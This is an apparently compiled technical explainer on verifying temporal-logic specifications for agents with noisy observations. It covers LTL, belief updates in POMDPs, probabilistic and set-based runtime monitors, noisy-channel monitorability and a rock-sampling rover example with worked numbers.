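# Checking temporal-logic specifications when the agent sees only noisy observations

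## What a specification over true states asks of an agent that sees only observations

A temporal-logic specification states precisely how a system may behave over time, including which conditions must never arise, which must eventually arise, and in what order. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a specification language in 1977, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) traces its use since then from concurrent programs to robotics and aerospace. Checking a program is comparatively simple because the checker can read the program's state directly. A robot that works from a camera has only its sensor readings, but its specification concerns where it really is and what is really in front of it. Usually, we can establish at most a probability that the robot satisfies the specification, and that probability depends on how the sensors err.

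### States, labels and formulas

Specifications are built from atomic propositions. An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false of a single true state (the actual condition of the agent and the world at one step) and that cannot be broken down into simpler statements. "The traffic light is green" is atomic, but "the traffic light is green or red" is not. A labelling function L: S → 2^AP maps each true state s to L(s), the set of atomic propositions that hold in s. Here S is the set of true states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.

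Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use a robot on an office floor as their running example. At its charging station in the lab, within range of the wifi router, the robot has the label {lab, charger, wifi}. As it drives off, the label changes to {lab, wifi} and then to {kitchen, wifi}. Whether a formula holds depends only on this sequence of labels. Propositions may also describe the robot's surroundings. For example, "there is a cup on the table" becomes false when a person takes the cup away, wherever the robot is.

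Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (⇒) and four temporal operators:

- Always, written G. G wifi means that the robot is within wifi range at every step.
- Eventually, written F. F charger means that the robot reaches the charger at some step.
- Next, written X. G (kitchen ⇒ X room) means that the robot is in the meeting room one step after each step in the kitchen.
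- Until, written U. ¬epoxy U charger means that the robot reaches the charger and keeps off the freshly coated epoxy floor until it does.

The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is shorthand for "true U φ", and "always φ", written G φ, is shorthand for "not eventually not φ". Operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF kitchen requires the robot to be in the kitchen infinitely often, whereas FG kitchen requires it to eventually stay there forever. Similarly, G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off the epoxy floor at every step, while ¬G epoxy only rules out a run spent entirely on it.

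Formulas of this kind describe infinite runs, so a computer follows them with a specification automaton, a finite machine that reads one label per step and tracks only what matters for the formula. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, draw one for G ¬A ∧ F B, "always not A, and eventually B". With a sink state for failures, three states are enough. The automaton starts in "waiting". A label that contains B but not A moves it to "good so far", and a label that contains A moves it from either state to "failed", which it never leaves. Any other label leaves it where it is. The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches "good so far" and stays there forever. A single occurrence of A therefore proves failure, but no finite part of the run can prove success, because A may still occur.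 Automata for other formulas can be far larger, doubly exponential in the worst case, though Bouton and colleagues note that heuristics usually keep them manageable.

### Why the requirement refers to true states

The requirement "the rover never enters a hazardous cell" is about the rover's true state, so it needs no rewriting when the rover gets a better camera. If the requirement were instead about sensor readings, such as "the hazard detector never fires", a rover with a dead detector would satisfy it even if it entered hazardous cells.

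A temporal-logic specification still expresses the intended task when the world model changes, which a reward function may not. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent wants to reach a goal without touching a bad state. The first action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. Under the formula ¬bad U goal, the first action succeeds with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below 1.

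Suppose the designer instead uses a reward of +1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step. The detour is worth 0.64 − 0.8r and the risky action 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, so the risky action is worth more only if r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, 0.8 − 4p is negative, so no penalty produces the intended behaviour. Discounted rewards penalise every visit to a bad state, and at this p the trap adds more expected discounted visits than the detour does.

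The requirement stays fixed, but the best policy and its probability of success still depend on the model, sometimes sharply. Littman and colleagues consider the formula "stay in the good state forever" with an action that keeps the agent there with probability q per step. The formula holds with probability 1 if q is exactly 1, but with probability 0 if q is 0.999999. No finite number of trials separates the two cases, so they regard plain LTL as too unforgiving for an agent that must learn its environment.

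*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes much of the reinforcement-learning literature on temporal logic as assuming that the agent can observe the propositions, either perfectly or with some noise. In the work of Bouton and colleagues, the agent instead has to infer from its observations which propositions are true.

### From observations to a belief

The usual model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a finite set of true states, a set of actions and a set of observations. T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the true state moves from s to s' when the agent takes action a, and O(o | s', a) is the probability that the agent then observes o. The agent never sees s or s'. It keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over true states, and after each action and observation it computes a new one:

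b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s), with the sum running over all states s.

The sum gives the predicted probability of each candidate state, based on the old belief and the world's possible transitions. The factor O then weights each prediction by how likely the observation is in that state. The sign ∝ means that the agent divides the results by their total so that the new probabilities add to 1.

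Suppose a door is hazardous with prior probability 0.1 and its condition does not change, so the sum returns the prior. A sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.1 if the door is hazardous and 0.8 if it is safe. After one "clear", the hazardous case has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the safe case 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the belief in a hazard is 0.01/0.73, about 0.014. If the sensor had reported "hazard", the weights would be 0.09 and 0.18, and the belief would rise only to one third, because false alarms on safe doors are common.

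A second "clear" would bring the belief down to about 0.002. This assumes that the two readings' errors are independent given the door's condition. If glare on the paint caused an error in the first reading and is still there, the second reading adds little. The belief also depends on the transition term. If the door could turn hazardous with probability 0.02 between readings, the belief after the second "clear" would be about 0.004.

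### The probability that a policy satisfies a formula

A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far, often by way of the belief. Once the policy π and the starting belief b are fixed, the model determines a probability distribution over runs of hidden states. The satisfaction probability Pr^π(b ⊨ φ) is the total probability of the runs whose labels satisfy φ. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives this definition in two layers, first the sequences of beliefs that the policy can produce, then the sequences of true states compatible with each. The labels depend on the true states and not on the observations, so observations affect the satisfaction probability only through the actions they lead to.

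In the door example, let A be "in a hazardous doorway" and B be "on the far side", and suppose the door is the only way across. An agent that walks through without looking satisfies G ¬A ∧ F B with probability 0.9. A cautious agent takes one reading, crosses on "clear" and otherwise stays put for good. It succeeds with probability 0.72, enters a hazardous doorway with probability 0.01, and never crosses with probability 0.27, which also violates the formula. If the requirement were only G ¬A, the cautious agent would satisfy it with probability 0.99, compared with 0.9 for the agent that doesn't look. Caution lowers the probability of satisfying G ¬A ∧ F B but raises the probability of satisfying G ¬A, so a satisfaction probability is hard to interpret without its formula.

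A probability must also be reported with the time at which it is assessed. Before the reading, the cautious agent's risk of entering a hazardous doorway is 0.01; after the agent observes "clear", the risk is 0.014. Both numbers are correct, but they are conditioned on different information. For larger problems, solvers combine the POMDP and the specification automaton into a product model, where each state records both the state of the world and the progress of the formula.

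The probability that a policy satisfies a specification does not determine whether the agent can tell if a particular run succeeded. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks*, give the example of a policy that completes its task half the time. After a run, the agent may or may not know the outcome, and the success probability is 50% either way. They therefore add a second objective, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome given the observations, measured as conditional entropy. For a success rate of one half, it ranges from 0 bits, when the observations determine the outcome, to 1 bit, when they give no information about it.

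### The true run, the reported run and the belief

Asking whether an agent satisfies its specification can mean asking whether the run of true states satisfies it, whether the run reported by the perception system satisfies it, or whether the agent satisfies a formula whose basic statements are about its belief, such as "whenever the agent is in the doorway, its belief in a hazard is at most 0.05".

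| Door | Reading | Probability | True run avoids hazard | Reported run avoids hazard | Belief in hazard at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hazardous | "clear" | 0.01 | no | yes | yes |
| hazardous | "hazard" | 0.09 | no | no | no |
| safe | "clear" | 0.72 | yes | yes | yes |
| safe | "hazard" | 0.18 | yes | no | no |

The reported run and the true run disagree with probability 0.19, mostly because of false alarms. The case in the top row is rare, but it is the harmful one, because the log shows no hazard and the belief formula holds even though the agent has entered a hazard. The belief formula agrees with the reports here only because of the chosen threshold. If the threshold were lowered to 0.01, a single "clear" report would no longer be enough to satisfy the formula.

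The agent can check a formula about its own belief as it goes, but not a formula about the true run. The check is only as reliable as the model behind the belief. If the sensor reports "clear" for 30% of hazardous doors rather than the 10% the model assumes, the agent will still compute a 0.014 probability of a hazard behind a "clear", while the real frequency is 0.04. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that a POMDP captures uncertainty about the state within one model but not uncertainty about the model itself.

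### Hidden states, unknown labels and faulty classifiers

An agent can be uncertain about the true labels for different reasons. For example, a robot may have a perfect map but not know its position on it, so it knows the labelling function but not its own state.

The robot may instead know its position exactly but not know what the places are. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) describe a drone that must visit region 1 and then region 2 without knowing which cells those are. Their model contains a fixed but unknown true label function and a table of probabilities for each cell's possible labels. Until the true labels are known, nobody can evaluate whether a planned path satisfies the formula. They assume that the drone's sensors read every label within range correctly, so the drone can learn a cell's true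 label by getting close enough to sense it.

When an agent relies on a classifier that makes mistakes, it can know its own position and still not know the labels. In the model that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues present, an agent in one place receives a true-or-false report about a proposition in another place, and the chance that the report is correct can depend on both places.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also stress that an unknown label behaves differently from a random event. A random transition is drawn again at each attempt, but a label is drawn only once, so a place cannot be hazardous on one visit and safe on the next if nothing there has changed. If a door has a 0.9 probability of being safe, the probability that ten crossings are all safe is also 0.9. A planner that treated the hazard as a new draw each time would calculate 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35.

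A POMDP can express all of this. The modeller puts the unknown labels in the hidden state, so each state consists of the agent's position and a complete assignment of labels to places. Transitions never change the assignment. Classifier mistakes go into the observation probabilities. If mistakes persist from one step to the next, as with the glare on the door, their cause must also be part of the hidden state.

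Including uncertain labels in the hidden state makes the model larger. One door whose label is uncertain doubles the number of states. If every label is uncertain, there are up to 2^(|S||AP|) possible assignments, which is 2^200, or roughly 10^60, for a ten-by-ten grid with two propositions. Partial observability also makes the model harder to solve. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) gives the complexity of maximising reward over a fixed number of steps, a problem that includes reaching a goal in that time. The problem is solvable in polynomial time when the agent sees the true state. For POMDPs it is PSPACE-complete, and so widely believed to need far more than polynomial time, even if every state has some chance of producing an observation that identifies it. Over an unlimited horizon, finding the policy with the highest probability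 of satisfying an LTL formula is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Practical methods therefore approximate, restrict the formulas they accept, or keep the uncertainty about labels separate from the randomness of the agent's motion.

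## A monitor that judges one run from noisy sensor readings

The easiest version of the problem involves no choice of actions. A run is over, and we want the probability, given its complete sensor log, that the hidden run satisfied the formula. Runtime verification means checking actual executions, and a monitor is the component that does it. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, also began with monitoring, which they rank as easier than verifying all of a system's runs or constructing a policy.

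### Following the hidden state and the automaton together

Without actions, a POMDP reduces to a hidden Markov model (HMM), with transition probabilities T(s' | s) and observation probabilities O(o | s).

Suppose a robot's surroundings are either safe or hazardous at each step. They start hazardous with probability 0.1. From one step to the next, safe surroundings turn hazardous with probability 0.1, and hazardous surroundings turn safe with probability 0.3. At each step, an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 when the surroundings are hazardous and 0.1 when they are safe. Over three steps, the log is clear, alarm, clear, where "clear" means no alarm sounded. What is the probability that the run satisfied G ¬hazard, which here means that none of the three steps was hazardous?

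*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to write the probability of a hidden run π given a sequence of observations τ as Pr(τ | π) Pr(π) / Pr(τ). The run that is safe throughout has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, and it produces this log with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, so the numerator is 0.0590. The denominator is the sum of the same product over all eight possible hidden runs, which is 0.0922. Given this log, the probability that the run was safe throughout is therefore 0.0590/0.0922, or about 0.64.

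Listing the runs soon becomes impractical, since thirty steps already allow more than a billion. The forward algorithm, the standard method for HMMs, avoids the list by keeping one weight per hidden state and updating the weights after each reading. To evaluate a formula, the monitor needs one weight w(s, q) for each pair of a hidden state s and a state q of the specification automaton. The update is

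w'(s', q') = O(o | s') Σ T(s' | s) w(s, q),

where the sum runs over the pairs (s, q) from which the automaton moves to q' on reading the label L(s'). This is the belief update with the automaton's progress attached. The weights stay undivided until the end, when the monitor divides the weight of the satisfying pairs by the total.

For G ¬hazard, the automaton has two states, "no hazard so far" and "failed". Only three pairs of current condition (hazardous or not) and automaton state can occur, because a hazardous step always means failure.

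| Reading | Safe, no hazard so far | Safe, failed earlier | Hazardous, failed | Total | Probability of no hazard so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.8100 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.8300 | 0.98 |
| alarm | 0.0729 | 0.0006 | 0.0760 | 0.1495 | 0.49 |
| clear | 0.0590 | 0.0210 | 0.0121 | 0.0922 | 0.64 |

The entry 0.0760, for example, is (0.81 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.7) × 0.8. The first product is the case where safe surroundings turned hazardous, the second is the case where an existing hazard persisted, and 0.8 is the probability that the alarm sounds when there is a hazard. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the log, and the same procedure handles any formula with a finite automaton over finite runs.

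### Why simpler calculations go wrong

A monitor that assumes the readings are correct feeds "safe, hazardous, safe" to the automaton and reports a violation. But the hidden run that matches the readings exactly has a probability of only 0.19, and a violation of any kind has a probability of 0.36. The monitor treats the automaton's state as known, even though that state is as uncertain as the labels.

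Tracking only the current hidden state doesn't work either. After the third reading, the belief that the surroundings are safe is 0.87, but 0.23 of that comes from runs that went through a hazard and came out again. The middle column of the table shows those runs separately.

Multiplying the beliefs in safety after each reading (0.976, 0.492 and 0.869) gives 0.42, well below the correct 0.64.

Part of the gap exists because each belief ignores later readings. A hazard at step 2 would probably have lasted into step 3 and set off the alarm again, so the final "clear" raises the probability that step 2 was safe from 0.492 to 0.662. The alarm also casts some doubt on step 1, whose probability of safety falls from 0.976 to 0.945. Revising earlier estimates with later readings is called smoothing, and here it raises the product to 0.54.

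The rest of the gap comes from treating the steps as independent. If step 2 was safe, step 3 was safe with probability 0.976. The earlier figure of 0.869 is lower because it allows for a hazard carried over from step 2. Similarly, if step 1 was safe, step 2 was safe with probability 0.695. Multiplying 0.945, 0.695 and 0.976 gives 0.64.

Revision also explains why the probability of no hazard so far, in the last column of the table, rises from 0.49 to 0.64, even though a run that has violated G ¬hazard can never recover. The final reading lowered the estimated probability of a hazard at step 2. A monitor set to intervene when a violation is more likely than not would have intervened after the second reading but not after the third.

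### Missing readings and uncertain models

Sometimes a reading is missing rather than wrong. In *Monitoring with uncertainty*, Bartocci and Grosu (2013) consider programs with real-time deadlines, where a monitor must sometimes switch off to avoid slowing the program down. Their method first learns an HMM of the program from complete logs. While the monitor is on, the events it records update the automaton's state directly. During a gap, the method uses the HMM to predict the missing events and a probability distribution over the gap's length to account for how many there were. Their formulas are about the program's visible events, so the automaton's state becomes uncertain only in gaps, unlike in the robot example, where it is always uncertain because the formula is about the hidden state.

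If the readings had been clear, missing, clear, the monitor would leave out the factor O at step 2, and the probability of no hazard would be 0.91. Leaving it out is reasonable only if alarms are no more likely to go missing than other readings. If hazards tend to disable the radio, a missing reading is evidence of a hazard, and the model has to include it as an observation.

Bartocci and Grosu report that the exact calculation often had more than ten times the overhead of the event monitoring it replaces. One alternative is to compute the updates in advance and store them in a table, merging distributions that differ by less than a chosen tolerance. This is fast but can take a lot of memory, and it requires knowing the possible gap-length distributions beforehand. Another alternative is a particle filter, which replaces the exact weights with sampled guesses. It moves each guess according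 to the model, weights it by how likely it makes the next event, and resamples in proportion to the weights. More gaps spread the guesses more widely, so the filter needs more guesses.

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that expects a message from ground control every 30 minutes. In autonomous mode, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, or an order to drive at maximum speed (0.05), stop (0.03) or drive at low speed (0.02). If no message arrives, the rover assigns these probabilities to the modes it may now be in. If the next message is "keep", which the protocol never allows in autonomous mode, the missing message cannot have been a ping.

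Their formalism separates the probability of being in a given state now from the probability that a particular sequence of messages was sent, including the missing ones. It can also describe protocols that no finite automaton can, such as one in which every "push" must have a matching "pop" later. When they translate an HMM into the formalism, the state probabilities agree with those of the forward algorithm.

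As with the door, these figures are only as accurate as the model. Lowering the false-alarm rate in the robot example from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the answer from 0.64 to 0.49, because the single alarm becomes stronger evidence. The calculation again assumes that sensor errors are independent given the hidden states. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) argues that earlier state-estimation methods for HMMs do not give a conservative estimate of risk, meaning one guaranteed not to be too low.

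One remedy is to use ranges for probabilities that are known only roughly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses interval HMMs, which give a lower and an upper bound for each initial and transition probability and cover every ordinary HMM within those bounds. If the chance of safe surroundings turning hazardous is between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability that our robot met no hazard is between 0.43 and 0.77, and a cautious monitor would report 0.43. Interval HMMs as defined there keep the observation probabilities exact, however, so they would not cover the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

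### Verdicts that every compatible run supports

A monitor can also work without probabilities and give a verdict only when the observations guarantee it. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) assumes a model of which runs are possible and an observer who sees only some atomic propositions. A possible run is compatible with the observations if it would have produced the same observations so far. The monitor outputs "true" if every compatible run satisfies the formula, "false" if every compatible run violates it, and "?" otherwise.

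The monitor computes the verdict from a set of possible states, without weights. After each observation, it collects every state the system could have reached while producing that observation. These states also record the progress of the formula, so the set corresponds to the belief support of the product model. A "true" or "false" verdict is permanent because further observations can only shrink the set of compatible runs. The probability in the robot example, by contrast, fell and then rose.

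Bollig shows that whether and when an observer learns of a hidden error can depend on what happens after it. Suppose a machine displays p at every step while it works, and an error does not change the display when it occurs. If the display always switches to r two steps after an error, the observer learns of every error two steps late. If it stays at p, the observer never learns of the error. If it always switches to r after a finite delay with no upper bound, the observer eventually learns of every error, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

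Some formulas are not worth monitoring in this way. Bollig calls a system and formula monitorable if every observation sequence has some possible continuation that leads to a definite verdict. Suppose first that the observer sees everything and that any run is possible:

- G p is monitorable, because a single step without p proves a violation.
- F p is monitorable, because a single p proves satisfaction.
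- F p ∨ G r is monitorable, because from any point a p would settle it.
- GF p is not monitorable, because infinitely many future occurrences of p always remain possible but never certain.

The earlier formula G ¬A ∧ F B is also monitorable, although a monitor can only prove it false. Monitorability requires only that a verdict always remain possible, even if the run never produces one.

Bollig proves that monitorability remains decidable when the observer sees only part of the system. The known complexity bounds are for the fully observed case. For LTL with future operators, deciding monitorability is PSPACE-hard and takes at most exponential space. If a Büchi automaton (a finite automaton for infinite runs) describes the property instead, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Checking a system against ordinary LTL is also PSPACE-complete, but if formulas can nest statements about what an observer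 knows, the complexity grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, because each level of nesting requires sets of the states from the level below.

Bollig's observer sees only some propositions, but it sees those correctly. We can still describe a noisy sensor by making "alarm" a visible proposition and "hazard" a hidden one, and specifying which combinations can occur. In the robot example, all four combinations of hazard or safety with alarm or silence can occur, so every log is compatible with a run that was always safe and with one that was not, and the monitor outputs "?" forever. It would do the same if the sensor erred once in a million readings, because it uses only whether a combination is possible, not how likely it is. If false alarms were impossible, a single alarm would prove a violation, however often the sensor missed hazards.

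Probabilities can also help when no finite run can settle a formula. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers, as a first idea, basing a monitor's confidence on the probability that the rest of the run will satisfy the formula. In the robot example, the robot has a 0.58 probability of meeting no hazard through step 4 but a probability of 0 of never meeting one, because after each safe step there is a one-in-ten chance that the next is hazardous. The formula GF ¬hazard, which no finite log can settle, holds with probability 1 because every hazard eventually ends.

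### Which verdicts survive a noisy channel

Noise can also enter between the sensor and the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention Mars mission messages that arrive out of order and drone telemetry losses that cause spurious readings. They extend LTL with operators for four kinds of damage to the finite sequence sent so far. The channel may repeat an entry (stutter), drop one (loss), swap two neighbours (reordering) or replace an entry with another (corruption). Larger errors are combinations of these. The framework, EDMon, assigns no probabilities to these errors.

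A verdict is trustworthy for a formula and a kind of damage if, whenever the received sequence leads to that verdict, the sent sequence would have led to it too. If this holds for "true", "false" and "?" alike, the formula is immune to the damage. For G ¬hazard, the definition gives the following results when the sensor itself is accurate:

| Damage | Is "false" trustworthy? | Is "?" trustworthy? |
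|---|---|---|
| stutter | yes | yes |
| reordering | yes | yes |
| loss | yes | no |
| corruption | no | no |

A lossy channel can drop hazard reports but never adds false ones, so a reported hazard still proves a violation. A log with no hazards proves little, because the channel may have dropped a report. The monitor never returns the verdict "true" for this formula.

Corruption is the hardest kind of error to tolerate. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if a formula is immune to corruption, its monitor gives the same verdict on every input, so it is useless. A formula immune to one corrupted entry is immune to any number of them, since the corruptions can happen one after another. Enough corruptions can turn any sequence into any other of the same length, so all sequences of that length must receive the same verdict.

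A limit on the number of corruptions makes monitoring useful again. Suppose a monitor must act when B has occurred at least k times, and the channel corrupts at most l entries. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the monitor should wait until it has received B at least k + l times. With a lower threshold, corrupted entries could make it act too early, and a higher threshold would make it miss cases where B must already have occurred k times. For example, if at most one entry is corrupted and the monitor receives two hazard reports, at least one hazard was real. If it receives none, there could still have been one hazard, but no more.

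Any number of the robot's sensor readings may be wrong. If the readings had been clear, alarm, alarm, the probability that the robot met no hazard would still be 0.11. A rule that assumes at most one error would treat the violation as certain.

A monitor can learn more from two channels with different faults than from either alone. Suppose both deliver the same three distinct readings, A, B and C, but the first may have swapped a neighbouring pair and the second may have corrupted one entry. Then A and B must be correct. If the sensor had sent B, A, C, for example, the second channel would have needed two corruptions to deliver A, B, C. The third reading remains uncertain, because the first channel may have swapped it with a fourth and the second may have corrupted it.

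Ferguson and colleagues also compare definitions of monitorability. The classical one, which matches Bollig's for a fully observed system, requires that a verdict remain possible after every finite sequence. Weak monitorability requires this after at least one. The formula p ∧ GF p is weakly monitorable, since a first step without p refutes it, but if p holds at the first step, no later observation can settle it. A third definition requires only that a verdict still be possible after one particular sequence, so it can be used to decide whether to continue monitoring. For X p ∨ GF p, a verdict is still possible after one step, but not after two if p was absent at the second. Ferguson and colleagues do not analyze complexity, and they think a complete set of axioms for EDMon is probably impossible.

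### Choosing actions without seeing every input

Controller synthesis can require the same certainty. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) constructs controllers for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. The controller sees only some of the environment's inputs, chooses outputs, and decides when to stop. It succeeds if, for every sequence of visible inputs, it stops at a point where the formula holds whatever the hidden inputs were. The stopping point cannot depend on the hidden inputs, because the controller does not see them.

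One of their examples has a visible input i, a hidden input u and an output o. If u is true at the last step, o must have matched i at some step. If u is false at the last step, i or o must have been true at some step. A controller that sees both inputs can finish in one step by copying i when u is true and setting o to true otherwise. A controller that can't see u may need two steps. If i is false, setting o to false meets only the first requirement and setting it to true meets only the second, so the controller does one and then the other.

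The usual solution tracks sets of possible states, as Bollig's monitor does. Alon and colleagues build these sets only as needed during the search for a controller, and their tool greatly outperforms earlier ones. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The same bound applies when the controller sees every input.

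## A rover that must find a good rock it cannot see clearly

A monitor checks a run that has already happened, but an agent that chooses its own actions can influence the run and use some of those actions to get better information. In 2020, Bouton and colleagues showed how to approximate the highest probability with which such an agent can satisfy its specification. One of their examples is a rover looking for a good rock, a task whose outcome is settled once the rover leaves the area.

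### Rocks of unknown quality

Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced rock sampling in 2004 as a test problem for POMDP solvers. A rover drives on a grid with an exit area and rocks at known positions. Each rock is good or bad, but the rover cannot see which. JuliaPOMDP's *RockSample.jl* (2019), a software version of the problem, has five basic actions (four moves and sampling the rock under the rover) plus one sensing action for each rock. Moves always succeed, and sensing a rock returns "good" or "bad".

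The sensor's efficiency η decays exponentially with distance to the rock, according to the documentation page *problems.rocksample package*. A reading is correct with probability (1 + η)/2, so the sensor is perfect at η = 1 and its readings are random at η = 0. If η halves every two cells, for example, a reading is always correct when the rover stands on the rock, correct with probability 0.75 from two cells away, and 0.625 from four. At the start, every rock is equally likely to be good or bad.

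Bouton and colleagues consider three formulas:

- G ¬bad: never take a bad rock.
- F good ∧ F exit: find a good rock and exit.
- F good ∧ F exit ∧ G ¬bad: find a good rock and exit, without ever taking a bad one.

On its own, G ¬bad is a poor specification, because a rover that does nothing satisfies it with probability 1.

We can work out the maximum probability of satisfying "find a good rock and exit" without a solver. The run ends at the exit, so the rover must sample a good rock first. Bad rocks do no harm under this formula, so the rover can ignore its sensor, sample every rock and drive out. It fails only if all k rocks are bad, which has probability 2^(−k) if each rock is independently good or bad with equal probability. The maximum is 1 − 2^(−k), or 0.75 for two rocks, 0.875 for three and 0.996 for eight. Adding G ¬bad cannot raise this maximum, but the rover then needs its sensor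 to avoid bad rocks.

### The product model and its goal set

The method begins by turning the formula into a specification automaton. For the formula with all three requirements, four automaton states are enough: no good rock yet, good rock taken, finished, and failed. The next step joins the automaton to the rover's POMDP. A state of this product model is a pair (s, q), where s gives the rover's position and the quality of every rock, and q is the state of the automaton. The transition probabilities are

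T'((s', q') | (s, q), a) = T(s' | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q' on the current label, and 0 otherwise.

The observation probabilities stay the same, because the sensor responds to the world, not the automaton. "Good" and "bad" are true only at the moment of sampling, so in POMDPModelChecking.jl, the software that accompanies the paper, labels depend on the action as well as the state. Its documentation page, *Model Checking Solver*, includes an example with two rocks on a four-by-four grid. The rover's model has 16 × 4 + 1 = 65 states, including one for a finished run. The product model has 65 × 4 + 1 = 261 states, including a sink for failures.

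As with the monitor, the belief covers the world and the automaton together. Suppose the rover samples a rock that is good with probability 0.9. Sampling doesn't reveal whether the rock is good, so the belief afterwards is 0.9 on "good rock taken" and 0.1 on "failed". The rover should now exit, because sampling another rock could only turn a success into a failure. If the formula were only "find a good rock and exit", the rover should sample another rock on the way out, in case the first is bad.

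The method then identifies a goal set of product states from which the formula is certain to hold. Here these are the states in which the automaton has finished; goals that must recur or hold forever need more care. The rover receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal set, at which point the run ends, and no other reward. Without discounting, a run earns 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so the expected total reward is the satisfaction probability. The optimal value of a belief b is therefore

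V*(b) = max over policies π of Pr^π(b ⊨ φ),

and any solver that maximises expected reward in a POMDP can be used for the formula. Up to this point, the construction is the same as for an agent that sees everything. Partial observability matters only when the solver has to compute V*.

### A value function built from linear pieces

A solver can list plans, but it cannot list the value of every belief, because there are infinitely many beliefs. Suppose exactly one of two rocks is good, and the rover has only enough power to take one rock and exit. Let b be the probability the rover assigns to the left rock being good. The plan "take the left rock" succeeds with probability 1 if the left rock is good and 0 if the right one is, so we write it as the vector (1, 0). Its success probability at belief b is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 0 = b. The plan "take the right rock" has the vector (0, 1) and succeeds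 with probability 1 − b.

Such vectors are called alpha vectors. Each has one entry per hidden state, giving the plan's success probability if that state is the true one. Multiplying the entries by the belief and adding them up gives a linear function of the belief, and the value function is the highest of these lines at each point:

V(b) = max over α of Σ α(s) b(s).

With only the two plans above, V(b) = max(b, 1 − b), which is V-shaped and lowest at b = 0.5.

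Now suppose the rover can take one reading that is correct with probability 0.8. If it takes the rock the reading indicates, it succeeds with probability 0.8 whichever rock is good, so this plan has the vector (0.8, 0.8). The value function becomes max(b, 1 − b, 0.8). The reading is worth taking when b is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the rover is more likely to succeed by taking the rock it already believes is good.

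A solver builds longer plans from shorter ones. For a chosen belief and action, it finds the best existing vector after each possible observation and combines them. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based motion planning in POMDPs with temporal logic specifications*, give the update with a discount factor. Without one, the new vector is

α_new(s) = Σ O(o | s', a) T(s' | s, a) α_o(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and observations o, and α_o is the vector chosen for observation o. In the example, α_o is (1, 0) after the reading "left" and (0, 1) after "right". If the left rock is good, the new entry is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the other entry is the same by symmetry.

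Point-based solvers do this update only at selected beliefs. They may miss good plans, but every vector they store belongs to a plan the rover can follow, so the highest stored line is a lower bound on V*.

### Why full knowledge gives only an upper bound

An upper bound can start from an easier problem, in which the agent sees the true state. The solver computes the best success probability V_full(s) for each state s and averages these by belief:

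V*(b) ≤ Σ b(s) V_full(s).

In the example with two rocks and enough power for one, a rover that sees the rocks always succeeds, so V_full is 1 in both hidden states, and its average is also 1. But at b = 0.5, a rover without a sensor succeeds with probability 0.5. The average is too high for this rover because reaching it requires taking the left rock in one state and the right rock in the other, and the rover cannot tell which state it is in.

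With one reading, the achievable value at b = 0.5 rises to 0.8. With three independent readings and a majority vote, it rises to 0.896, and it approaches 1 as the number of readings grows. The gap between the average and the achievable value therefore depends on how much the agent can still learn before it has to commit.

The gap between full and partial observation can be small. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In one version, somebody steals an unknown amount of fruit before the game starts, and the players see only which kinds of fruit they can still pick. The best strategy wins with probability 0.666 if the players can see all the fruit and 0.660 if they cannot.

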